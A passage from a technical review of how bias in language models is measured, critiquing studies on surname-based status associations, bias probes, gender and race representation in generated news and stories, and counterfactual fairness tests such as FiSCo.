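|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

Gemini and Claude strongly associated elite surnames with high status but gave people with those surnames almost no advantage. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, found that the effect was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero for five models. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to pass, and the effect for Llama 4 Maverick was close to the limit. Elite surnames still gave no reliable advantage when the explicit weights for each kind of evidence were removed from the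 prompt.

The correlation between association and leakage was 0.20 across the eight models, but eight is too few for a useful estimate (95% confidence interval about −0.59 to 0.79). This correlation also uses raw score differences, although the models scored on very different scales. With the standardised differences in the table, it becomes about −0.19. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. Any correlation would be hard to detect because the decisions barely varied with the surname. The surname had a near-zero effect in the models with the strongest associations, which is better evidence that a stereotype need not affect a score.

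The study was meant to include repeats of some tests, including a version in English, but these were cancelled because spending had reached $7.10, above the $6.75 limit for going ahead. The results therefore apply to one set of prompts in one language.

### Why the two results can both be true

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the link between association and decision.

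| | Bai and colleagues | Abdullah X |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Divide two roles between two people | Score one application |
| Relevant evidence | Short profiles invented by the model | Four kinds of evidence, identical for every name |
| Sign of group | Labels and names for race, gender, religion and health | Surnames that suggest class |
| Models | GPT-4 for the link to decisions | Eight newer models |
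| Placement of the tasks | Same prompt | Separate prompts |
| Link found | Odds multiplied by 2.68 per point | Correlations of 0.20 and 0.07 |

The results are compatible. Bai and colleagues forced a choice between two people with little to distinguish them except their group, which is when a stereotype can most influence the answer. Abdullah X supplied enough evidence to determine the score. GPT-4's milder bias in the yes-or-no version fits this explanation, since that version also removed the comparison between two people.

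This is still only the most likely explanation, because the difference might instead come from the newer models or the subtler sign of group membership. A better test would have the newer models choose between two Chilean applicants for one scholarship, first with no qualifications listed and then with them included. For now, an association score seems more useful for warning about bias in open-ended choices than for predicting how a model will score detailed applications.

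### Paired sentences and diluted text

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, propose a statistical reason why internal measures predict behaviour poorly. They study linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, here to detect which group a sentence mentions. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random sentence mentioning one group above a random one mentioning the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

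The tests covered gender, race, religion and age in six models: four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and Qwen2.5 7B. On paired sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC was 1.00 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group. With a hundred sentences and fewer mentions, the AUC can be as low as 0.55, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

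Most of the fall is simple arithmetic. The researchers gave sentences that mention no group a random label, so a probe can only guess at them. If 30% of sentences mention a group, the chance that neither sentence in a random comparison does so is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Even a probe that gets every other comparison right can reach only 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. For a share α of sentences that mention a group, the limit is:

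maximum AUC = 1/2 + α(2 − α)/2

The full formula also accounts for overlap between the groups' vectors, but in these models it was too small to matter. A more powerful classifier wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the text. With 300 sentences, the probe can't reliably detect anything unless at least 5% or 6% of them mention a group. Hai and Li recommend calling a negative result below that level "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

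This explains only part of the gap between association and behaviour. An AUC of 1 shows that a model's vectors distinguish "he" from "she", as any competent model's must, but not that they link doctors with men. Dilution could matter for hate speech detection, where many tweets don't mention a group, but it can't explain the Chilean results, because every application in the comparison carried a surname. The researchers also made the diluted text from templates with neutral words such as "person", so it was less realistic than it sounds.

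### BiasLens and the case for internal scores

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, found much closer agreement between internal and behavioural measures. Their method, BiasLens, represents a concept, such as "doctor", as a vector. It first trains a classifier at each layer of the model to distinguish sentences about the concept from random web text. It then shifts the model's internal values towards the concept until the classifier gives the concept a probability of 99.9%. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the values from before and after the shift into thousands of more interpretable features. The difference between the two sets of features is the concept vector C.

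For a target concept t and two reference concepts r₁ and r₂, such as "male" and "female", the bias score is:

score = |cos(C(t), C(r₁)) − cos(C(t), C(r₂))|

The absolute value means that the score shows the size of the bias but not its direction.

To check the scores against behaviour, the researchers had three models classify Yelp and IMDB reviews as positive or negative. The targets were six review topics, such as food and service, and the references were positive and negative sentiment. The table gives the rank correlation between BiasLens and four behavioural measures.

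| Model | Performance gap | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

The performance gap compares how well a model classifies reviews that mention a topic with how well it classifies the rest. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison for positive reviews only. Individual fairness measures how much the model's answer changes when the sentiment words in a fixed template change. Group fairness compares the overall mix of answers for the two sets of reviews.

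The headline correlation of 0.94 is limited evidence because each correlation is calculated from only six topics. With so few, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. For Llama, BiasLens's ranking matched one measure's exactly and was nearly the reverse of another's. The equal opportunity figures are also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.43 and 0.60 for the two Gemma models instead of 0.14 and 0.89.

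None of these behavioural tests concerned people. For gender and occupations, Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with SEAT, where the correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.79, and with a test of how predictable sentences are to the model, but neither measures a decision. They also report that a patient's insurance can bias a model's diagnoses, but the evidence is that the cosines between surgery and two types of insurance differ by 0.11. The review experiment does support the narrower conclusion from WinoBias that an internal score can track behaviour when both concern the same concepts.

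### Reliability and validity

Psychologists say a score has criterion validity if it predicts a relevant outcome, such as a hiring decision. An association score can fail this check because stereotypes don't affect the decision, or because the score doesn't measure stereotypes properly. Checks of reliability, convergent validity and discriminant validity help to distinguish these cases. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that researchers working with embeddings often skip these checks and simply call a distance between vectors "bias" or "creativity".

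Reliability requires a score to stay about the same when nothing relevant has changed, for example when a researcher paraphrases the prompt or repeats the run. An unreliable score can't predict decisions well, because random error weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability here is the share of a score's variation that isn't random error. If both scores have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. This may partly explain why the correlation between GPT-4's associations and the embedding scores doubled when Bai and colleagues averaged over prompts.

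Convergent validity requires a score to agree with other measures of the same thing, which the Chilean study shows can be hard to achieve. When Abdullah X let models decline to infer status from a surname, GPT-5.4 Mini declined every time, although its forced answers had favoured elite surnames by 40.80 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred status for every elite surname and for none of the others. The forced prompt seems to measure whether a model can express an association, while the optional prompt seems to measure whether it does so when it can decline. A study that reports only one of these should specify which it means by "association".

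To have discriminant validity, a score must not vary with unrelated properties of the text, such as topic, length or word frequency. Scores for whole documents are especially prone to this problem. Suppose that two letters have the vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3), where the first number represents praise for ability and the second represents topic. The letters have opposite values for praise, but their cosine similarity is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8 because they share a topic. The rare surnames in the Chilean study provide a good discriminant check. All eight models gave elite surnames higher status than rare ones, so the association wasn't just a reaction to unusual names.

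For documents, Li and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite each text to remove the concept of interest while keeping the topic, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. A researcher studying reference letters could remove the praise for ability and keep the job description. The subtraction works only if the rewrite changes nothing else, so someone still has to compare the two versions. The model that rewrites the text may also have gender stereotypes.

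## Who appears in generated news articles and stories

A model can also be biased in whom it writes about. To measure this, researchers have the model write many articles or stories, count the people or words associated with each group, and compare the counts with a reference distribution. Counting words needs no embeddings, so an embedding model's own stereotypes can't affect the score. But the result depends on the reference, and some scores are well above zero even when the text is unbiased.

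### News written from headlines

In *Bias of AI-generated content*, Fang, Che and colleagues (2024) collected 8,629 articles that The New York Times and Reuters published between December 2022 and April 2023. They asked seven models to write a news article for each headline. The models were Grover (a 2019 model built to write news), GPT-2, two versions of GPT-3, an early ChatGPT, a model from Cohere and the smallest LLaMA. All seven are long out of date, so the results are historical, but researchers still use similar bias scores.

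For gender, the researchers counted 20 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "women", and 20 matching male words, but not first names. For race, they counted "white", "black" and "Asian" when an occupation or a gendered word followed, as in "black teacher". They also used a Google tool to find the names of people with Wikipedia pages, and looked up each person's race by hand. This gave them 27,453 names. Invented people have no Wikipedia pages, so the racial results probably reflect which well-known people a model mentions more than which characters it invents.

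### The Wasserstein distance

Each article then has a distribution, such as 60% male and 40% female words. The researchers compared the distributions of the generated article and the original using the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that turns one distribution into the other:

W(f, g) = minimum of the sum of λᵢⱼ × d(i, j) over all pairs of groups i and j

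Here λᵢⱼ is the share moved from group i to group j, and d(i, j) is the distance between the groups. Fang and colleagues set this distance to 1 between different groups and 0 between a group and itself. Suppose the original article has 60% male and 40% female words, and the generated article has 75% and 25%. The optimal plan moves 0.15 from female to male across a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.15.

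When all groups are equally far apart, the Wasserstein distance equals a simpler measure, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. With two groups, this is the absolute change in either group's share. With three, it is the largest of the three absolute changes.

The Wasserstein distance is useful when categories have an order. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) applies it to five-point ratings of how offensive a text is, because confusing "not offensive" with "very offensive" is a bigger error than confusing neighbouring ratings. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses it for survey answers on an ordered scale and total variation for unordered ones. Income is also ordered. Counting each step between income levels as 1, the distance would be 0.10 if 10% of a model's characters changed from poor to middle-income, and 0.20 if they changed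 from poor to rich.

Fang and colleagues averaged the distance over all pairs of articles. For gender, GPT-2 had the highest average, 0.3201, and ChatGPT the lowest, 0.1536. ChatGPT's figure means that the share of female words in each of its articles was, on average, about 15 percentage points higher or lower than in the original.

### Distances above zero without bias

An absolute distance can't be negative, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose two unbiased writers each draw ten gendered words at random from the same source, which is 60% male and 40% female. The variance of each writer's male share is 0.6 × 0.4/10 = 0.024. The difference between them has twice that variance, 0.048, and so a standard deviation of 0.22. The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, or 0.17, which is higher than ChatGPT's score even though both writers are unbiased.

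With 40 words each, the average difference would fall to 0.09. Short articles therefore tend to get higher scores. The originals averaged 675 words, against 292 for ChatGPT and 208 for LLaMA. Real articles are also noisier than random draws, because gendered words cluster together. A profile of one woman may use "she" and "her" a dozen times, and all of them would change if the subject were a man.

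The models also had less information than the reporters. A reporter who knows that the judge in a headline is a woman will write "she", but the model has to guess. Fang and colleagues describe their scores as a measure of how differently models and journalists present the same facts, but a headline contains few of those facts. A useful baseline would be the distance between the original article and one that a person wrote from the headline alone.

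GPT-2's high score may partly reflect drift from the headline. A weak model that starts writing about other people will get a large distance, whether those people are men or women.

### Signed shifts

A signed shift is a group's share in the generated article minus its share in the original. Because it keeps the direction of each change, random rises and falls cancel out over thousands of articles. Fang and colleagues published these shifts for race, and their averages are enough to calculate the shifts for gender.

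ChatGPT's average gender distance of 0.1536 over 3,594 articles adds up to a total change of 552. The female share fell in 1,158 of those articles, by 0.2450 on average, which accounts for 284 of the total. The remaining 268 must come from articles where it rose. The net fall is therefore 16, or about 0.4 percentage points per article. The table gives the same calculation for every model, next to the published racial shifts. Shifts are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant racial shift.

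| Model | Gender distance | Female shift (calculated) | Race distance | White shift | Black shift | Asian shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.241 | −7.3 | 0.374 | 20.07* | −11.74* | −8.34* |
| GPT-2 | 0.320 | −1.0 | 0.403 | 3.62* | −1.97* | −1.65* |
| GPT-3 (13 billion) | 0.186 | 1.2 | 0.266 | 4.67* | −4.13* | −0.55 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 0.169 | −0.7 | 0.244 | 2.47* | −2.27* | −0.20 |
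| ChatGPT | 0.154 | −0.4 | 0.233 | 2.35* | −1.93* | −0.42 |
| Cohere | 0.197 | −0.4 | 0.267 | 2.60* | −2.68* | 0.08 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.230 | −0.4 | 0.291 | 2.65* | −2.80* | 0.15 |

Only Grover clearly reduced the share of female words. The other models' shifts are about the size of their margin of error, roughly one percentage point, so Fang and colleagues' conclusion that all seven models show "noticeable bias against females at the word level" is too strong. The evidence on race is better. Every model mentioned white people relatively more and Black people relatively less than the original articles, although the changes were under five points for six of the seven.

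GPT-2 has the largest racial distance, but Grover's shift towards white people is more than five times as large as GPT-2's.

Both measures leave out any pair in which either article has no words for the groups being compared. If a model removed every person from a story about a woman, neither measure would count that omission. Because of these exclusions, each model's average also covers a different set of articles. For gender, the sets range from 2,818 articles for LLaMA to 5,671 for Grover.

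Averaging signed shifts can hide real differences, because opposite biases cancel out. If a model made stories about nurses more female and stories about engineers more male by the same amount, its average shift would be zero. In *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) found a similar pattern in how much information models gave to men and women. They found no significant difference within broad categories such as jobs or health, but answers to individual questions often favoured one gender. Such gaps matter to someone who asks only one question, but they are evidence of bias only if they are larger than the gaps between two answers to the same version of the question.

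A researcher can guard against cancellation by calculating signed shifts separately for topics chosen in advance, such as sport and health.

### Articles selected because they mention women

Fang and colleagues based their conclusion about women on a different figure, the percentage of articles in which the generated version had a lower share of female words than the original. They counted only articles whose original contained at least one female word. The figure was 56.63% of 2,045 articles for ChatGPT and 73.89% of 3,037 for Grover.

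This selection makes the female share appear to fall even without bias. Suppose every article has two gendered words, each with an independent 40% chance of being female. Of the originals, 36% have no female word, 48% have one and 16% have two. Leaving out those with none raises the originals' average female share from 40% to 62.5%. New articles written with the same 40% chance still average 40%, so the share appears to drop by 22.5 points. The new article has a lower female share than the selected original in 48% of pairs and a higher share in only 12%.

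Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Many of the selected originals have more female words than usual by chance, and that excess doesn't carry over to the new article. Real articles contain more gendered words than those in this example, so the effect is probably smaller, but it works in the same direction.

The researchers then report that the female share fell by an average of 24.50 points in ChatGPT's "female prejudice" articles. They had defined those articles as the ones in which the share fell, so the average could only be negative. The figures for Black people (62.10% of articles and a fall of 30.39 points) have the same two problems. The signed shift of −1.93 points avoids both because it uses every pair. A researcher interested in articles about women could instead select them by headline, which is the same for both versions.

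### Tone and topics

Fang and colleagues also compared the tone of sentences about each group. They assigned a sentence to the group with the most words in it, so a sentence about a male novelist's harsh treatment of women counts as a sentence about men. They then used a program called TextBlob to score each sentence's sentiment from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). For each group, they compared the average sentiment in the generated article with the average in the original. The article's bias score is the largest absolute difference for any group.

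The gender scores ranged only from 0.1396 for Cohere to 0.1701 for GPT-2. They don't show whether a model treats women worse than men, because a model that wrote more positively about everyone would also get a high score. Sentences about women became more negative in fewer than half of the articles for six of the seven models, as did sentences about Black people for all seven. ChatGPT had the lowest figures, at about 39% for both groups. These results give little sign that the models described women or Black people more negatively than the journalists did.

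To compare whole documents, the researchers used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to find 250 topics. They linked a topic to a group if it appeared in sentences about that group much more often than chance would predict. One topic in ChatGPT's articles had 483 sentences about men, 9 about women and 157 about neither, so it counted as male. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the shares of male and female topics in each pair of articles.

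ChatGPT's score was 0.2452 for gender and 0.3163 for race. The researchers again concluded that every model was biased against women, but the published averages imply a net shift towards female topics in five of the seven models. Only Grover and GPT-2 shifted away from them. Female topics declined in 1,361 of ChatGPT's 5,262 articles, by 0.2667 on average, but the same calculation as before gives a net shift of about 11 points towards them. The researchers seem to have linked topics to groups separately for each model's text, so part of the shift could come from some topics switching groups.

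In a further experiment, the researchers asked the models to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, the view that men are superior or central. ChatGPT refused 89.13% of these requests. Of the articles it did write, 59.97% had a lower female topic share than the original, compared with 25.86% under the ordinary prompt. So the topic measure seems to respond to deliberate bias, although the few requests that ChatGPT accepted may not be typical.

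### Choosing a reference distribution

Fang and colleagues chose human-written news as their reference because expecting equal shares of words about each group would be unreasonable for many stories. An article about Argentina's men winning the football World Cup should contain more male words than female ones, and comparing it with a human-written article on the same event accounts for that difference.

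The earlier benchmark they were departing from, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, uses equal shares. Its measure of demographic representation counts the words for each group across all generated texts. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, a software package that includes the measure, write it as:

count(g) = sum of C(w, Y) over all words w for group g and all texts Y

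C(w, Y) is the number of times word w appears in text Y. Dividing each count by the total for all groups gives the shares, and the score is their total variation distance from equal shares:

score = ½ × sum of |share(g) − 1/k| over all k groups

If the texts contain 75 male and 25 female words, the score is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. The maximum for k groups is (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.67 for three, so scores for gender and race are not on the same scale. A related measure, stereotypical associations, is calculated the same way but uses only the texts that contain a chosen word, such as "nurse".

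HELM pools the words from all texts before it takes the absolute value, so its score contains much less random noise than an average of article-by-article distances. The score still depends on the word lists. In one of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' examples, four sentences contain "she", "her", "he" and "him", which gives a score of zero, meaning perfect balance. The sentences also contain "mother" and "aunt", but neither word is on the female list. Adding them would make the count four female words to two male and raise the score to 0.17.

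The best reference depends on what the researcher wants to know. Equal shares are easy to calculate and don't carry past inequality into the standard. They suit fiction, where no facts determine who the characters are. They make less sense for news, or for groups of very different sizes. In a comparison of white, Black and Asian people, for example, each group should receive a third of the mentions, whatever its size.

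Real-world shares are the right standard for testing whether a model exaggerates an imbalance. The researcher has to choose the population, because the share of women among engineers varies by country and year, and between graduates and senior managers. A model that matches the real-world figures will still repeat the existing imbalance.

Using human text as the baseline controls for subject matter better than the other two, but it assumes that human writers are unbiased. Fang and colleagues chose outlets with a reputation for accuracy and still found that the average article had significantly fewer female words than male ones. A model that copied this imbalance exactly would get a bias score of zero. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the problem by separating coverage bias (what gets reported) from presentation bias (how it is reported), and claim to measure only the second.

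Reporting each group's share, along with the distance from more than one reference, would let readers apply their own standard. A single distance doesn't allow this because it doesn't show which group gained.

### Characters in StereoTales

A researcher can avoid choosing an outside reference by comparing a model's stories about one group with its stories about others. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are much more recent than the news study's.

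Each prompt asked for a story of about 200 words, fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and set a scenario, such as a job interview or a hospital visit. The 79 attribute values and 36 scenarios gave 2,844 prompts in each language, which native speakers translated by hand. The values covered 19 attributes, including gender, religion, income, education, occupation and geographic origin. Race was not included, so Black and white Americans fall into the same category.

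The prompts also told the models to reveal many details of the character's social and economic background. This gave the researchers more to measure, but it may have encouraged stereotypes, since a writer with 200 words to convey someone's class, religion and politics will use familiar signs. The results may overstate how often stereotypes appear in the stories users normally request.

Three small language models labelled each story by choosing a value for each of the 19 attributes from a fixed list. The final label was the majority choice, or "unknown" if there was no majority or the story gave no clear evidence. The researchers checked 30 English and French stories by hand. The models' labels contradicted the human reader's on 4.8% of attributes and were "unknown" on another 8.7% where the reader had found a value. There were no errors on gender, but the occupation label contradicted the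 reader's in 13% of the stories. The check is small for a dataset of this size and doesn't measure accuracy in Hindi or Arabic.

The statistical analysis had two stages. For each pair of attributes, such as income and education, the researchers first used a version of Fisher's exact test to check whether the second varied with the first more than chance would allow. They kept only pairs with at least a medium-sized relationship. They then tested each combination of values, such as low income and basic education, for over-representation. Both stages corrected for the large number of tests. A combination also needed a lift of at least 2:

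lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

P(b | a) is the share of stories with value b among those whose prompt specified a, and P(b) is the share among all stories compared. If 10% of all characters work in the arts but 29% of non-binary characters do, the lift, P(b | a) / P(b), is 2.9.

To decide which associations were harmful, the researchers recruited 247 people in the UK, about 90% of them white. Each person rated 50 associations on whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and said separately whether the pattern was common in real life. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Each association received only about eight ratings, so one or two people could change its label.

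### Associations with class, gender and language

The study found 1,580 over-represented associations. Raters considered about 200 of each model's associations harmless and between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 99.7% on a standard multiple-choice test of bias, produced harmful associations too.

Many of the harmful associations concerned class. The table shows some that Le Jeune and colleagues list on their website, from the analysis that combined all languages.

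| Attribute in the prompt | Over-represented in the stories | Models (of 23) | Lift | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Manual trade | Basic education | 23 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Non-binary | Arts and creative work | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Low income | Insecure job | 22 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Administrative work | Woman | 6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
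| Farming | Illiterate | 5 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Some of these patterns are also common in reality; people with low incomes do have less education on average. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that repeatedly casting poor characters this way can still add to the stigma of poverty. That concern is reasonable, but assessing it requires the human ratings, because lift can't distinguish a stereotype from an ordinary fact. The average rating of 3.0 for low income and insecure jobs suggests that the raters disagreed about that association.

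The models' ratings agreed moderately with the human ones (rank correlation 0.62). The models rated stereotypes about income, education and employment as slightly less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. The gaps were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

The minimum lift of 2 probably explains why gender is so rare in the table. A conditional share can't exceed 100%, so the lift can't exceed 1/P(b). About 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women, so the highest possible lift for "woman" is 1/0.6 = 1.67. Even if every administrative worker in its stories were a woman, the association would fall below the minimum. About 60% of GPT-5 Mini's characters were men, so no association with "man" could reach the minimum either.

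The website also lists associations by language, including those with lifts below 2. In all ten languages, farming and business are linked to men, and arts and administrative work to women. Except for administrative work, the lifts are between 1.5 and 1.7. The main results therefore show few gender associations partly because their threshold excludes lifts below 2.

Lift has the opposite problem, because a few stories with a rare value can produce a very large figure. The largest harmful lift in the combined analysis, 116.7, links children to asexuality in one model's stories, and may reflect how the extraction models labelled child characters more than how that model portrayed them.

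Le Jeune and colleagues also found that stereotypes varied by language. When they analysed each model separately, about half of the harmful associations appeared in at most two languages. The link between rural life and illiteracy, for example, appeared almost only in languages the researchers associate with developing countries. But each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, so a moderate association could pass the test in one language and narrowly fail it in another. On the website's list, 57 of 265 harmful associations appear in all ten languages. The differences between languages are probably real, but counting which associations pass a threshold can exaggerate them.

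An association that appears when a prompt specifies one attribute may also reflect a different attribute. In 12 models, Christian characters had basic education unusually often. The researchers suggest that in English the label "Christian" tends to produce working-class Latin American characters, so the stereotype may concern class and migration more than religion. In 14 models, heterosexual characters were also associated with basic education. Writers rarely mention that a character is heterosexual, so a prompt that specifies it may lead to an unusual kind of story.

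Forbidding stereotypical portrayals in the request reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### Concepts found without a fixed list

StereoTales can only find associations between the 19 attributes on its list. It would miss a tendency to describe women as nervous, because nervousness isn't on the list. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) instead drew the list of descriptions from the stories. They covered gender, race and religion, in English only, using Llama 3.2 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters and Qwen3 8B.

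The models wrote stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters in one of 87 places, such as a school. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, then listed each character's main traits and split compound descriptions into simple ones. An embedding model grouped phrases with similar meanings. In a check of 50 stories, Qwen3 32B found 99% of the traits that the researchers had identified, and 93% of the traits it listed were correct.

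For each concept Y and group A, the framework calculates a distinctiveness score within a category of places:

S(Y, A) = [n(A, Y) − smallest n(B, Y) among the other groups B] / N(A)

Here n(A, Y) is the number of descriptions of characters from group A that include the concept, and N(A) is the total number of descriptions for that group. A concept counts as associated with A if its score is above zero and a chi-squared test for differences in the concept's frequency between groups gives a p-value below 0.05. Qwen3 32B then removes concepts that apply to a group by definition, such as "female" for women.

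With two groups, the score is the difference between them. With more than two, the score subtracts the smallest count, which can be misleading. Suppose that, in 100 descriptions of each group, "nervous" appears in 30 for Asian characters, 29 for Black, 28 for Middle Eastern and 10 for white characters. The first three groups score 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, and all three pass, although the only clear finding is that white characters are rarely described as nervous. Pan and colleagues interpret a high score as showing that a concept is much more frequent for one group than for any other, but showing that would require subtracting the largest count among the other groups.

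In the published results, the top three racial associations for both white and Asian characters include "anxious" in stories about law and policy and "nostalgic" in stories about arts and leisure.

The gender results are easier to interpret because there are only two groups. In single-character stories by the smaller Llama model, women were distinctively "determined", while in two-character stories they were more often "nervous" or anxious. So when StereoTales records that a model wrote about a woman in a given job, the model could be giving her quite different personalities depending on who else is in the story.

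The number of associations is a poor measure of bias in this framework. In two-character stories, the smaller Llama model produced 630 associations for white characters, 590 for Black characters and 684 for Asian characters. These totals combine praise, criticism and neutral description, and nobody rated the associations for harm, as the UK panel did for StereoTales. Some are also chance results, since about one in twenty unrelated concepts would pass a test at the 0.05 level. Asking for stories about difficulties and conflict raised the number of associations for women from 277 to 524 and produced descriptions such as "struggles to communicate" for Asian characters. A negative prompt makes unhappy characters likely for every group, so the useful evidence of bias is the difference between groups under the same prompt.

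## Same question, different names: testing whether answers differ by group

Counting characters measures whom a model writes about. But many users ask for advice, and for them it matters whether a model would give John and Mary the same advice if they asked the same question. Researchers test this with counterfactual prompts, which are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name. This is difficult because a model usually answers differently each time, even when the prompt is unchanged.

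A single pair of answers can't show whether a model treats two names differently. Suppose a model advises people at random to rent or buy a home, each half the time. If a researcher asks once as John and once as Mary, the advice will differ half the time even though the name has no effect. Two matching answers wouldn't show that the name has no effect, either. The researcher needs many answers to each version of the prompt and a way to compare the two sets of text.

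### Sentiment after a changed word

In an early version of this method, Huang, Zhang and colleagues at DeepMind compared the tone of generated sentences (*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, 2019). In one example, GPT-2 wrote 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 of the same sentence about an accountant. A sentiment program scored each continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the baker's scores were generally higher.

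The share of "positive" continuations depends on the cut-off, so the researchers averaged over every possible one:

distance = average over all cut-offs t of |share above t for word 1 − share above t for word 2|

This average equals the Wasserstein distance, used above for news articles. It was 0.13 for the baker and the accountant. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two sets of 1,000 would differ by about 0.014 by chance, so random variation probably doesn't explain the gap.

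For their main experiments, the researchers trained two models and tested them on 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, half of them female, using ten sentence openings for each category. They used three sentiment programs in case one was biased. The simplest only counted positive and negative words. It was less accurate than a BERT classifier on a standard test (69.6% against 92.7%), but it had learned no associations with names or jobs.

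Further training reduced the distances but made the continuations less relevant. In the model trained on news, the strongest treatment cut the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation from 9.9% to 1.8%. A model that ignored the occupation would have a distance of zero, so the lowest distance is not always best.

Sentiment scores also miss differences in content. A model could use equally cheerful language to advise women to take a technical course and men to take a management course.

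### Comparing answers claim by claim

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, compare the content of answers instead. Their method, developed at Amazon, is called FiSCo, for Fine-grained Semantic Comparison. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first splits each answer into separate claims. For each pair of answers, it then checks every claim in one against the full text of the other. A claim counts as entailed if the other answer fully supports it, contradicted if the other answer conflicts with it, and neutral otherwise. The similarity of the two answers is:

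similarity = (α × entailed + β × neutral + γ × contradicted) / total number of claims

The researchers set α to 1 and the other two weights to 0, so the score is the share of claims from both answers that the other answer supports. Suppose each answer makes five claims. If the second answer supports four of the first's claims and the first supports three of the second's, the similarity is 7/10, or 0.7. Contradicting a piece of advice therefore lowers the score no more than leaving it out.

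One of the paper's examples compares a woman planning a master's degree in computer science with a man planning one in engineering management. BERTScore, an embedding-based measure, gives the two sentences a similarity of 0.95, while FiSCo gives 0.27. But the woman is a software engineer and the man is a mechanical engineer, so their professions may explain part of FiSCo's lower score.

FiSCo then asks whether answers are more alike within a group than between groups. With ten answers for women's names and ten for men's, there are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs between the groups. Each group also has 45 pairs of its own, which makes 90 within groups. Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, gives the final score:

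t = (mean between − mean within) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the between-group and within-group similarities, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pairs. If the average similarity is 0.50 between groups and 0.56 within them, and both standard deviations are 0.15, then t is −2.75 and the p-value is about 0.006. FiSCo flags a question as potentially biased when the p-value is below 0.05.

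### Agreement with human labels

The researchers wrote two kinds of prompts. In the first, a person gives their name, job and home state and asks for advice, for example on finding volunteer work. The second asks the model to describe something about a named person, such as their approach to teamwork. Crowd workers judged whether each question was realistic and suitable for ChatGPT, and 82 of 167 passed.

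To check the similarity score, trained annotators compared three answers to the same question and chose which of two was closer in meaning to the third. FiSCo's score matched their choice in 80% of cases, compared with 77% for SimCSE, the best of the embedding methods. The annotators often disagreed with one another before a verifier settled the label (Cohen's kappa 0.395, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels cover only similarity of meaning, since nobody judged whether an answer was biased.

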